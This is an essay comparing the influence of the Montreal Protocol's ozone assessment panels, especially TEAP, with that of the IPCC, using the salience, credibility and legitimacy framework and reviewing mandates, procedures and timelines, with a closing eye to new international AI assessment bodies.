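# Salience, credibility and legitimacy: why ozone panels shaped decisions more directly than the IPCC, and what that means for AI assessment

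## The ozone panels, the IPCC and the question of influence

Governments that share an environmental problem often ask a standing group of experts to gather the existing science and report back. Two of the best-known arrangements date from 1988. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has three expert panels that advise its member governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) covers climate change, and its member governments commission and accept reports written by scientists. Governments have acted on the ozone panels' reports far more directly than on the IPCC's. It is still unclear how much of that difference comes from the way the panels work and how much from the problems they work on.

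### Two problems and two treaties

Ozone high in the atmosphere shields life from harmful solar radiation. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains how human-made compounds of chlorine and bromine thin it. Air currents carry the compounds upward until ultraviolet light breaks them apart. Over Antarctica, the freed atoms interact with cloud particles and destroy ozone, opening a "hole" each year. The best known of these compounds are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to control ozone-depleting substances, and every country has since ratified it. These governments, known as "the parties", take decisions at a yearly Meeting of the Parties. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that they have phased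 out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Many firms switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so in the Kigali Amendment of 2016 the parties agreed to cut them too.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, cites the 2022 ozone assessment in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material may delay recovery by up to a decade, according to research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among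 the smallest in decades, but an unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Even so, a scientist quoted by NOAA estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

Climate change has a much wider set of causes. Carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases trap heat, and people release them by burning coal, oil and gas, clearing forests and farming. In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set the general aim of keeping greenhouse gases below a dangerous level. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 they aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own emissions target. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, sets phase-out schedules for named substances, with more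 time for developing countries.

### What an assessment is

The ozone panels and the IPCC write assessments, which are formal, public efforts to gather and judge existing knowledge so that decision makers can use it. This definition closely follows Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the opening chapter of a book that compares assessments on subjects from climate to water management. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. "Public" excludes the private advice a minister gets from a science adviser. The decision makers can be officials, company managers, campaigners or farmers. Assessments were already common in the IPCC's early years, with experts completing two or three a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain alone from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s.

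### The panels and the working groups

The ozone panels have their legal root in the treaty itself. Article 6 of the Protocol, which the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* reproduces, obliges the parties to review their controls at least every four years from 1990, on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts beforehand. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started the process in 1988, and the first Meeting of the Parties approved the panels a year later. There were four at the outset, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004). The technology panel and the economics panel merged after the parties' second meeting in 1990, which left the three of today:

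- The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and on related questions about the atmosphere, including the links between ozone and climate. Hundreds of scientists contribute to its reports and review them. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) offers the executive summary of the latest one, with the full text due at the end of 2026.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ozone loss does to human health and to the environment.
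- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) judges which substitutes and reductions are feasible. It has about 20 members, and committees of roughly the same size work under it on particular uses of the chemicals.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panel Overview* explains that the panels' main findings also go into a joint synthesis report every four years. TEAP reports much more often. It sends the parties a progress report each year and writes what this report calls decision-requested reports, which answer a stated question formally asked by a decision-making body. Its terms of reference make it policy-neutral, so it informs policy without recommending any particular policy.

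WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC to assess the science of climate change and, in the words of the foreword to the IPCC's first volume on the subject, to formulate "realistic response strategies". It divided the work among three working groups, an arrangement that has largely lasted. Working Group I assesses the physical science. Working Group II assesses impacts, and now also how people can adapt to them. Working Group III originally had to formulate response strategies and today assesses ways of reducing emissions, under a rule of policy neutrality much like TEAP's. Each group's report comes with a Summary for Policymakers, a short text that governments approve line by line with the authors present.

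The two systems therefore pair up by task.

| Task | Ozone panel | IPCC counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what is happening to the atmosphere | Scientific Assessment Panel | Working Group I |
| Describe the harm to people and nature | Environmental Effects Assessment Panel | Working Group II |
| Judge what people can do about it, and at what cost | TEAP | Working Group III |

A fair comparison would pair TEAP with Working Group III, because both write options-oriented reports, which set out possible measures with the feasibility, cost or effect of each. Comparing TEAP's advice on refrigerants with Working Group I's chapters on physics would mostly show how their jobs differ.

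Even that match is loose, because TEAP covers a few product markets, whereas Working Group III's first report covered a large part of the world economy. TEAP's five committees deal with foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide (a fumigant), medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration with air conditioning and heat pumps. Working Group III's first report had subgroups on energy and industry, agriculture and forestry, coastal zones, and the use of natural resources.

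### Influence and the three qualities

Influence here means a change in beliefs, agendas, policies or behaviour that would not have happened without the assessment. Clark and colleagues at first looked only for changes in policies and behaviour. They widened the definition because an assessment's effects can be indirect and slow, and the narrower test would miss a government that had come to see a problem differently but had not yet acted. It is hard to show that a change depended on the assessment, because governments may cite a report in a treaty decision they would have made anyway.

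*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines three criteria by which potential users judge an assessment. Salience is how relevant users find the information to a choice they face, including whether it arrives in time. Credibility is how far they believe the information meets scientific and technical standards. Legitimacy is how far they believe the process was fair and took account of the interests affected.

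A forecast of the season's total rainfall has little salience for a farmer who has to decide when to plant, because that decision depends on the week in which the rains begin. (Cash and colleagues make this point about timing.) If the weather service adds a start date but the farmer doubts it because last year's was badly wrong, the forecast lacks credibility. If the service has a good record but the farmer learns that the forecasters consulted only the big estates about which crops and districts to cover, the farmer may suspect that even an accurate forecast serves someone else. The forecast then lacks legitimacy. The book that Clark and colleagues introduce includes a study of why some farmers in Zimbabwe built El Niño forecasts into their planting decisions while others did not.

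Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements that people make about an assessment, so the same report can score well with one audience and badly with another. For example, the IPCC's founders gave priority to credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries questioned how few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world the early IPCC included. The IPCC did set up a special committee to bring developing countries fully into its work. Cash and colleagues also argue that an assessment needs enough of all three qualities at once, and that efforts to raise one can lower another.

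### The puzzle

WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC and also sponsor the ozone science assessment, and some of the same people have worked in both. Robert Watson co-chaired the ozone science panel and later chaired the IPCC. Susan Solomon, who led early expeditions to study the Antarctic ozone hole, later co-chaired the IPCC's Working Group I.

The ozone panels and the IPCC have affected decisions differently. A government that wants to keep using methyl bromide for a critical purpose has to nominate that use, a TEAP committee reviews the nomination, and the parties normally decide within the year. Broader findings can lead to decisions just as quickly. At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, TEAP and the science panel presented an update on HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, showing that observed levels in the atmosphere did not match what countries had reported. The parties adopted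 a decision on it at the same meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat. But the panels' direct route to the parties does not guarantee a strong decision, or any decision. The HFC-23 decision was modest, encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking the science panel for more analysis. The parties also failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, although they acknowledged the importance of the issue.

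The IPCC influences decisions less directly than the ozone panels did. In 2006, Clark and colleagues cited it as an example of a body that had become a primary source of information for a treaty, the climate convention, without formal ties to it. Its influence within countries can be weaker still. A Belfer Center study of India found that the IPCC and similar bodies had only a limited effect there, and one reason it gave was that global environmental issues ranked low on the national agenda, which no redesign of the IPCC's reports would have changed.

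The Indian case points to the main difficulty, which is that the difference in influence may come from the panels, the problems, or both. Scholars whom Clark and colleagues review have explained the varying influence of assessments by political context, by the maturity of the science and the degree of consensus about it, and by the design of the assessment. The ozone and climate cases differ in all of these respects, and also in sequence. The Montreal Protocol existed before its panels did, so the panels could not have influenced its adoption, only what the parties did with it afterwards. But from the start they advised a body of governments that was obliged to review its own controls, whereas the IPCC was created four years before there was a climate convention to advise.

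The Kigali Amendment does not fit a simple division between easy and hard problems, because the ozone treaty's parties took on a climate problem with the same panels advising them. The 2022 ozone assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). However, the HFCs it controls are a small group of industrial chemicals, and in that respect they are more like CFCs than coal.

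Nobody can rerun the ozone negotiations without TEAP, so all the evidence is indirect. Mandates and rules of procedure show who may ask the experts for what, but those powers may go unused. Meeting records let researchers trace a decision back to a report. This comes closest to evidence of cause, provided the report wasn't just cited to justify a decision already made. Interviews and surveys show how participants judged an assessment, though people may overrate work they took part in. Comparative studies have few assessments to compare, and those differ in many ways. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this and said they meant to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses.

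Why the ozone panels had more direct influence than the IPCC is now a practical question, because governments are building similar bodies for artificial intelligence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The International AI Safety Report, a series of expert reports on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already begun after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. These bodies could benefit from copying the ozone panels' design if that design explains the panels' influence, but it could achieve much less for AI if the panels were influential mainly because ozone depletion involved few producers and workable substitutes were available.

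## The theory of salience, credibility and legitimacy

If the design of the ozone panels explains their influence, it must have changed how governments saw the panels' advice. The Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme at Harvard, gives the fullest account of how that could happen. Its members proposed that people act on an assessment only if they find it salient, credible and legitimate. Later scholars often shorten this to CRELE, for credibility, relevance and legitimacy.

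### Where the framework came from

Clark and colleagues recall starting the project with a narrower idea. They expected an assessment's influence to depend mostly on the content of its reports and on the links between the people who wrote them and the people who used them. They were especially interested in how institutions make an assessment credible. With some leads from earlier literature but no specific hypotheses, they studied a first set of cases to find out why some assessments seemed to matter a great deal and others very little.

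A review halfway through the project changed the plan. In almost every case, what seemed to matter was the longer process in which scientists, officials and others gathered data, argued and learned from one another, rather than the published report. Credibility was also only one of three things that users cared about. The researchers went back to their cases to look for all three more systematically, and added new cases on how large-scale assessments reach local decisions.

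The researchers explored the three qualities partly in the same cases that had suggested them, so it is not surprising that the qualities fit those cases well. Clark and colleagues left the testing to other scholars and worded the main finding cautiously, writing that reaching a minimum on all three qualities "appeared to be a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for influence.

The project's case studies barely cover ozone. This matters because the success of the ozone panels could not support a theory that had been fitted to them. Of the project's three books, the one that Clark and colleagues introduce has chapters on climate change, biosafety, acid rain, toxic chemicals and groundwater, but none on ozone. *Earthly politics*, edited by Jasanoff and Martello (2004), has no ozone chapter either. *Assessments of regional and global environmental risks*, edited by Farrell and Jäger (2006),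 has one, by Edward Parson, on how experts assessed the technological options for managing ozone depletion. The ozone panels are therefore a largely independent test of the theory, but not a fully independent one, because the project built on an earlier comparison of ozone depletion, acid rain and climate change.

### Judgements, not properties

Cash and colleagues call the three qualities "attributions" to stress that they depend on who is judging. They illustrate this with the High Plains Aquifer, the underground reservoir that supplies farms across much of the central United States. State officials trust the state geological survey's assessment because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and other scientists have reviewed the work. Landowners doubt it because they think the geologists don't know the conditions on their land. The state's water plan is relevant to officials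 who allocate water across the whole state, but landowners don't see their own concerns in it. Rules that seem fair to the state, which owns the water, seem unfair to people whose livelihoods they affect but who had no say in them.

Most users can't check the science themselves, so they judge it by whether scientists or interest groups seemed to control the outcome, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. They are also more inclined to find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. If a researcher asks fifty governments what they think of a panel, the answers may therefore partly reflect the panel's shared reputation rather than fifty independent judgements.

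### The argument in three steps

Cash and colleagues explain why all three qualities matter by starting with a simple situation and adding people to it. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to ban a cleaning solvent and has one chemist to advise. The chemist can say how long the solvent stays in the atmosphere, but the minister may already accept that it is harmful and want to know whether factories could clean circuit boards with something else by next year. The problem of salience is that the chemist won't find out what the minister needs to know without talking to the minister.

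Suppose the minister also hears from a second scientist, and one says the substitute works while the other says it corrodes the boards. Both answers are salient because they address the minister's question, so the choice between them depends on credibility, and the minister will probably listen to whichever scientist seems more plausible.

Finally, a second minister joins, from a country where most factories are small and can't afford new equipment. The experts' answer may be relevant and correct, but they studied only large factories, and this minister wants to know who decided that. The dispute is now about legitimacy: who set the agenda, whose concerns the experts considered and which options they left out. Such suspicion can be strong between countries. Clark and colleagues describe a school of thought in international relations which holds that governments expect information from other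 governments to be an attempt to manipulate them.

Cash and colleagues call these situations caricatures. They show how each quality could matter on its own, but not how often it does.

### Thresholds

The framework's boldest claim is that salience, credibility and legitimacy must each reach some minimum, and that strength in one can't make up for falling short in another.

Cash and colleagues give the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 as their example of a failure of salience. It was written mainly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty to conserve species and ecosystems. The assessors asked questions that didn't much interest those governments, so the assessment lacked the information they needed for their decisions, and they largely ignored it. The case fits the theory, but Cash and colleagues describe it only briefly, drawing on earlier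 work by Kal Raustiala and David Victor. They don't show that the governments found the assessment credible and fair, so a lack of salience may not be the only reason it was ignored.

They also do not say where the thresholds lie, only that thresholds exist and vary by issue and over time. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first brought together regional groups of people with a stake in the results to help set its agenda, which served salience and legitimacy. Smaller groups of experts then did the analysis, which served credibility.

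### When one quality costs another

If officials help experts choose their questions, the answers will probably be more useful to those officials, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the findings. Experts who keep officials at a distance avoid that suspicion but may answer questions that nobody in government is asking. The same kinds of steps can also improve two of the three qualities at once. The table adapts Cash and colleagues' summary of these tradeoffs and joint gains.

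| Quality the organisers try to raise | How this can lower another quality | How this can raise another quality |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Contact with decision makers makes the science look political (credibility) | Local knowledge improves the findings (credibility) |
| Credibility | Isolated experts lose touch with users' questions (salience); a narrow membership shuts people out (legitimacy) | Other disciplines ask new questions (salience); experts from excluded groups join (legitimacy) |
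| Legitimacy | Wider participation moves the focus away from what some users need (salience) | More decision makers take part (salience); new kinds of knowledge come in (credibility) |

Plant breeding is an example of this conflict. Scientists kept farmers out of conventional programmes because they feared that involving them would make it impossible to standardise field trials. The research stayed credible, but farmers had no part in it, and the new crops often lacked the taste or storage life they wanted.

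In the cod fisheries off Newfoundland and Labrador, by contrast, fairness and accuracy went together. Before the stocks collapsed, government scientists estimated their size using catch data from the offshore fleet. They had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. The inshore fishermen thought the process unfair, and it also left out evidence that the stocks were in trouble.

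Cash and colleagues found that fisheries managers generally value scientists' information more when the scientists work more directly with them. But other people may trust it less. In Newfoundland and Nova Scotia, inshore fishermen attacked the government's scientific advisory committee as subject to the same politics as the fisheries department. Panels that mainly serve a group of governments, as the ozone panels do, may be able to accept this loss of trust more easily than panels that also have to convince the public.

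Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, identified four potential trade-offs in bodies that link biodiversity research to policy, so the tensions are not limited to the Harvard cases. But the framework allows for almost any result. Contact with governments can raise credibility or lower it, and Cash and colleagues admit they have found no formula for balancing these qualities.

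### Boundary organisations

Instead, they propose boundary organisations, which can make the trade-offs less severe. These organisations work between groups such as scientists and decision makers, manage the contact between them and answer to both sides.

One of their examples is the Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which began work in 1994 and provides El Niño forecasts for Hawaii, Guam and other US-affiliated Pacific islands. Its staff regularly meet water managers, farmers, emergency officials and people in the fishing industry to learn what they need to know, such as how the flow of a particular stream will change. They take those questions to climate modellers and explain the resulting forecasts to the users. Local agencies also supply rainfall and streamflow data, which makes the forecasts more specific and easier for islanders to believe. The centre answers to NOAA through its funding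 contracts, and the local agencies can stop working with it if the forecasts don't help them. Southern Africa had no equivalent organisation, and many farmers there received forecasts late or did not know how to interpret them.

In southwest Nebraska, a water district manager and a county agricultural adviser connect the scientists who model the aquifer with the farmers and officials who use the models. Farmers and officials choose the questions, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists control the research and put it through peer review. Cash and colleagues call the boundary between the two groups selectively permeable, meaning that users' questions can cross it but political pressure on the science can't.

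They also use the term "boundary objects" for things that both sides can use for their own purposes. A water manager on Guam may use a climate forecast to allocate water, while a scientist uses the same forecast to understand the climate better. An assessment report can also be a boundary object.

Several water districts in Texas had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to regulate pumping but lacked the models that might have persuaded local people to accept it. The contrast with Nebraska suggests that go-betweens help, but Nebraskans had been developing their system since the 1970s, and those twenty years of practice may have mattered more.

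### Criticisms and replies

Heink and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, objected that the three concepts are vague and hard to measure. In the cod case, for example, scientists left out the inshore fishermen's observations. That could be a failure of legitimacy, because they ignored people, or of credibility, because they ignored evidence. Cash and colleagues count it mainly as a failure of legitimacy, but another researcher could reasonably disagree. The best reply is that the three concepts describe people's judgements, which researchers can ask about. A survey can ask officials whether the advice arrived in time, whether they trusted the figures and whether the authors had considered their country's concerns. This works only if the researcher settles the questions in advance and doesn't sort the complaints into categories afterwards.

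Ulrich Heink has also helped to extend the framework. *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy* (2015), which he wrote with Sarkki, Tinch and other colleagues, keeps the three qualities and adds a fourth, iterativity, because scientists and policymakers usually deal with each other continuously.

A more radical criticism is that the list reflects what scientists care about. Dunn and Laing's *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* (2017) drew on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in the urban water sector and proposed different criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. These partly relabel salience, since Cash and colleagues' definition already covers timing and whether the scope of the information suits the decision. But neither credibility nor legitimacy appears by name on the new list. Policymakers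 may take both for granted until something goes wrong, in which case interviews about everyday work would understate their importance. Or both may matter less in city water departments than in treaty negotiations, where governments have more reason to distrust each other.

The theory can also become circular if analysts infer users' judgements from the outcome, concluding that governments found a report salient, credible and legitimate because they acted on it, or that it lacked one of these qualities because they ignored it. Clark and colleagues separate the steps in their model, which runs from the assessment to users' judgements of it and then to changes in beliefs, institutions and policies, with a separate arrow for causes unrelated to the assessment. Maintaining that separation in practice requires measuring the judgements independently of the outcome, preferably before it.

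In the project's main book, Stacy VanDeveer attributes the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe mostly to changes in the wider political context, not to changes in the assessments. This could be evidence against the framework, but because users judge salience, it could also mean that the new politics made the same information more salient. If the framework can accommodate every change of context in this way, it explains very little. In another chapter, Liliana Andonova gives more weight to the design of assessments. Polish and Bulgarian actors responded differently to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and she traces this to differences in how the assessors worked, from data collection to the final reports.

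Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of science and politics, questions the separation between science and policy that much talk of "science advice" assumes. She argues that scientists draw this line themselves, partly to protect their authority. The cases she collected with Martello connect how people understand environmental problems to how they manage them. On this view, politics enters an assessment long before any government reads it. For example, whether experts add up greenhouse gas emissions by country or per person affects which governments look most responsible.

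The framework already includes some of this. Cash and colleagues treat the boundary between science and policy as something people negotiate, and Clark and colleagues conclude that influential assessments involve the "coproduction" of knowledge, in which the people affected help to produce it. Jasanoff also contributed to the project, co-editing one of its books and signing the *Foreword* (2005) to another with Clark. Even so, her view makes cause and effect harder to separate. If a successful treaty raises the standing of the science behind it, governments' high opinion of the ozone panels may be partly a result of the Montreal Protocol's success.

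More recent work has applied the framework more than tested it. In *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (2020), David Cash, one of the framework's originators, and Belloy asked whether it still holds up given digital technology, demands for equity and a "post-truth" public. They concluded, from what they call tentative explorations, that it remains useful. *Quality Knowledge for Climate Adaptation?* (2022), a collection of papers, revisits the three criteria in settings such as climate services in Sweden and Norway. One of the papers lists effectiveness alongside them, which may be sensible in a checklist but would make a theory meant to explain effectiveness more circular. In 2026 researchers were still using the framework as a guide to good practice, in one case to describe how an Austrian advisory council manages the quality of its own advice.

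Some authors now treat the proposition as established. Oliver and Pearce write in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a report for the British Academy, that the perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy of evidence determine whether it is used. The project's own members had sometimes made nearly as strong a claim. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues write in *Information as Influence* that the three attributions "determine whether" audiences change their thoughts, decisions and behaviour. The "necessary, but not sufficient" wording is easier to defend and to test.

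### What would count against the framework

A single assessment that clearly changed a decision, even though the people who made the decision had already judged it irrelevant, unreliable or unfair, would refute the claim that all three qualities are necessary. The project's main book contains one possible example. Assessments from a European and North American agreement on air pollution, which Noelle Selin examined, significantly influenced global negotiations over persistent organic pollutants, a group of long-lasting toxic chemicals. If negotiators from other regions followed those assessments despite thinking their concerns had been ignored, legitimacy was not necessary, but the case fits the framework if they thought the process was fair enough.

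The threshold claim could separately prove false if exceptional trust in the scientists regularly led governments to act on advice they rated as barely relevant. The qualities would then compensate for one another, and an assessment body could put its effort into whichever was easiest to raise.

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are not sufficient for influence, so an assessment that users rate highly but ignore would not refute the framework. If that happened often, though, the framework would do little to explain influence. For ozone and climate, the most useful evidence would be the same governments' ratings of TEAP and Working Group III, collected before the decisions in question. If the ratings were similar, the three qualities could not explain the gap in influence, and the cost of acting or the availability of substitutes would be a more promising explanation. Higher ratings for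 TEAP would support the framework, unless they appeared only after the substitutes had proved to work.

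## What the mandates and procedures say

TEAP, one of the ozone panels, works under nearly the same ban on policy advice as the IPCC, and the IPCC's mandate includes assessing options for cutting emissions. The written rules therefore don't support the common explanation that the ozone panels have more influence because they advise governments on what to do, while the IPCC may only describe the problem. The rules differ more in what happens before and after the experts write. The parties to the Montreal Protocol put questions to their panels, receive the answers and take the decisions themselves, sometimes within a year. The IPCC reports to its own member governments, which negotiate climate treaties in a separate body.

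### What the neutrality rules forbid

TEAP's terms of reference date from 2012, and the Ozone Secretariat still described them as the latest version in a 2026 paper. *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the Secretariat's guide for new delegates, reproduces them. Under these terms, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". They also bar it from judging the merit or success of any country's plans, strategies or regulations.

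The IPCC's principles are, if anything, slightly looser. Its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", but they may deal objectively with the scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that bear on particular policies. The principles also require the IPCC to assess options for adaptation and mitigation. In a public statement, IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing policy-relevant information, including on ways to avoid climate change, without prescribing policy.

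"Neutral" could mean that the experts don't recommend a policy, or that their findings don't favour one. Only the first is realistic. A report showing that one measure would avoid a thousand times as much warming as another favours that measure, even if it recommends nothing. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a study of how the IPCC describes itself, adds that the IPCC is both governmental and scientific, so it is concerned with governing the world as well as understanding it. The same is true of TEAP, whose members the parties appoint.

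TEAP's terms do contain an exception that matters. It may present recommendations "when specifically requested", and the parties have made several standing requests of this kind:

- When a government nominates a critical or essential use of a banned chemical, a TEAP committee recommends a decision to the parties.
- When a party reports a new substance that may deplete ozone and that firms are likely to produce in large amounts, the science panel estimates how much harm it could do. TEAP then recommends actions that the parties might consider.
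- The Kigali Amendment came with an exemption for certain kinds of cooling equipment in very hot countries. TEAP has to recommend which kinds the parties should add to the list or remove from it, probably for the first time in 2028.

The parties wrote the test for critical uses of the fumigant methyl bromide. A use qualifies only if losing the chemical would cause significant market disruption and the user has no feasible, acceptable alternative. The committee applies this test to a particular crop in a particular country, so when it makes a recommendation, it is carrying out a policy that governments have already chosen. The request about new substances comes closer to policy advice, because TEAP has to suggest what governments might do about a chemical they haven't yet decided to control. In 2018 the parties narrowed this request to substances that nobody had reported before.

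The IPCC makes no case-by-case recommendations like these. Its nearest equivalent is the work of a task force. Climatewords' *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* explains that this group develops methods for calculating and reporting national emissions. Governments use them in their reports to the climate convention. Here, too, experts give practical instructions within a policy that governments have already agreed.

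### The rules side by side

The ozone science panel needs its own column, because its procedures resemble the IPCC's in some respects and TEAP's in others.

| | TEAP | Ozone science panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks the question? | The parties, by formal decision | The parties, by formal decision | Member governments meeting as the Panel, sometimes after an outside request |
| Who chooses the authors? | The parties appoint the panel; committee co-chairs appoint most committee members | Co-chairs and a steering committee, after suggestions from the parties | Elected scientific leaders, from nominations by governments and observer organisations |
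| Who reviews the drafts? | TEAP and its committees | Outside scientists | Outside experts, and later governments too |
| Who controls the final text? | The members, by consensus | The scientists, who approve the summary line by line | Governments, who approve the summary line by line with authors present |
| How long does it take? | Under a year for most exemptions; four-yearly for full assessments | About two years of drafting and review, every four years | Five to seven years between full assessments |
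| Who must consider the result? | The parties | The parties | The Panel itself, before the report goes to the climate convention |

### Who asks, and how narrowly

In 2023 the parties set the terms for the 2026 ozone assessments in *Decision XXXV/3*, giving the science panel ten topics and TEAP eleven. Some topics are broad, such as the future of the ozone layer, but others are close to yes-or-no questions. For example, TEAP has to find out whether factories that make hydrofluoroolefins, a newer family of refrigerants, are leaking HFCs.

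These lists have grown more detailed. According to NOAA, the parties set out their terms for the 2018 science assessment in one paragraph, requesting a review "as dictated by the needs of the parties" and two estimates about remaining emissions. The terms for 2022 had eight topics. Longer terms should make a report more salient to the governments that wrote the terms, but could leave less room for problems that no government has noticed. The parties guard against this by asking the panels to report any significant development that the experts think deserves attention.

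Between the big assessments, the parties ask for much narrower reports. The Ozone Secretariat lists each TEAP report with the decision that requested it. In one decision, the parties asked whether asthma inhaler propellants that contribute less to global warming are available, feasible, affordable and safe, and how far they have entered the market in developing and other countries. A small group of specialists can answer those questions, but would struggle to work out within a year how the world should decarbonise, whatever their mandate.

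The IPCC also takes requests. Its principles tie its work to tasks set by the governing bodies of WMO and UNEP and to supporting the climate convention. In March 2009, more than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo to advise on whether the IPCC should write a report on extreme events, disasters and adaptation. *IPCC Process* recounts that the Panel agreed to write it a month later in Antalya. The 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming began with an invitation from the climate convention's parties, so decision-makers themselves requested it.

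TEAP and the IPCC differ in how often they receive requests and in who decides whether to act on them. TEAP gets several requests a year from the body it serves. At the IPCC, the Panel can accept or decline a request, and according to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, it has written criteria for choosing among possible special reports.

Governments also approve the outline of each IPCC report, which gives them early influence, mostly over which topics the authors cover. *Governmental Approval*, a study of the process, describes governments opposing even the terms "fossil fuel" and "Nationally Determined Contributions" (countries' own emissions targets under the Paris Agreement). Oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change, and some disputes carried over from the treaty talks. After the outline is approved, the authors draft on their own.

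### Who writes and who checks

Governments have more say over TEAP's membership than over the authorship of either large science assessment. Individual parties nominate its members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for renewable terms of up to four years. The goal is for about half the members of TEAP and its committees to come from developing countries. TEAP publishes a table of the expertise it has and lacks, so that governments know which kinds of experts to nominate.

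TEAP members serve as individual experts. They can't represent a party while serving, and they may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. They can work for a company with a stake in the outcome, but they have to disclose the interest and may have to step back from the topic. TEAP can exclude a member from an area of work by a three-quarters vote. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict of interest, since the rules call for a mix of perspectives. Allowing members to work for interested companies gives TEAP access to people who know whether a new refrigerant works in a real factory, but it poses some risk to the panel's credibility with outsiders.

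TEAP's meetings are closed to observers, and outsiders see its drafts only by invitation. The members write by consensus and have to reflect minority views. TEAP reviews its committees' reports but can't rewrite them. It can attach comments and, if the committee's co-chairs agree, correct errors. Outsiders can submit information beforehand, and members of the public can comment on the finished text.

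The IPCC is much more open. It adopted its *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* of reports in 1999 and had amended them at seven sessions by October 2013 (IPCC, 2013). An older version already had three stages of review: by experts, by experts and governments together, and by governments alone for the summaries. Expert review normally lasted eight weeks and never less than six. According to a guide from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, review editors check that authors take the substantive comments seriously and that the text reflects genuine controversies.

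The ozone science panel uses a similar scientific review. More than 100 outside reviewers sent over 3,500 comments on the first drafts of its 2022 assessment, and review editors oversaw the revisions, according to the executive summary from NOAA and the other sponsors. About 230 scientists from 30 countries wrote or reviewed the assessment.

The IPCC has more open drafting and wider review than TEAP, but TEAP has shaped decisions more directly, which suggests that these features are not the main sources of influence. Governments may accept a fairly closed process when they have appointed the members and set the question. The comparison is weaker evidence of how the wider public would see such a process, because few people outside the industries concerned have reason to read a TEAP report.

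### Who has the last word on the text

Like the IPCC, the ozone science panel uses line-by-line approval. In July 2022, 74 steering committee members, authors, reviewers and other experts met in Geneva for five days and went through the executive summary line by line.

At the IPCC, government delegations approve the summary. The stakes are high because its sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiating texts. *Politics of Approval*, another study of the IPCC, finds that the struggle over climate politics is most visible in the approval session. Afterwards, the chapter authors adjust the underlying chapters to match the approved summary. In return, the IPCC's findings get an endorsement from governments that TEAP's reports lack, which makes it harder for governments to dispute the science later.

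The parties can't edit TEAP's text, but they can ask for further analysis. In May 2026, TEAP estimated how much money developing countries would need from the treaty's fund over the next three years. The parties discussed the estimate at their mid-year working group. They agreed on guidance for a supplementary report, according to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists the supplement among its volumes for September, and in November the parties settled on $695 million.

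A government that has nominated a use of methyl bromide can respond to the committee's first recommendation before the committee issues its final one. Governments therefore influence what TEAP writes by supplying information and asking further questions. At the IPCC, a delegation that dislikes a finding can try to change its wording, but with TEAP it has to make its case at the Meeting of the Parties, where it is openly arguing about policy.

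### How long an answer takes

For methyl bromide, governments submit nominations by 24 January. The committee publishes its first recommendations around May, the parties' working group discusses them in June or July, and the Meeting of the Parties normally decides at the end of the year. A government that misses the January deadline must wait for the next year's round, unless it can claim an emergency.

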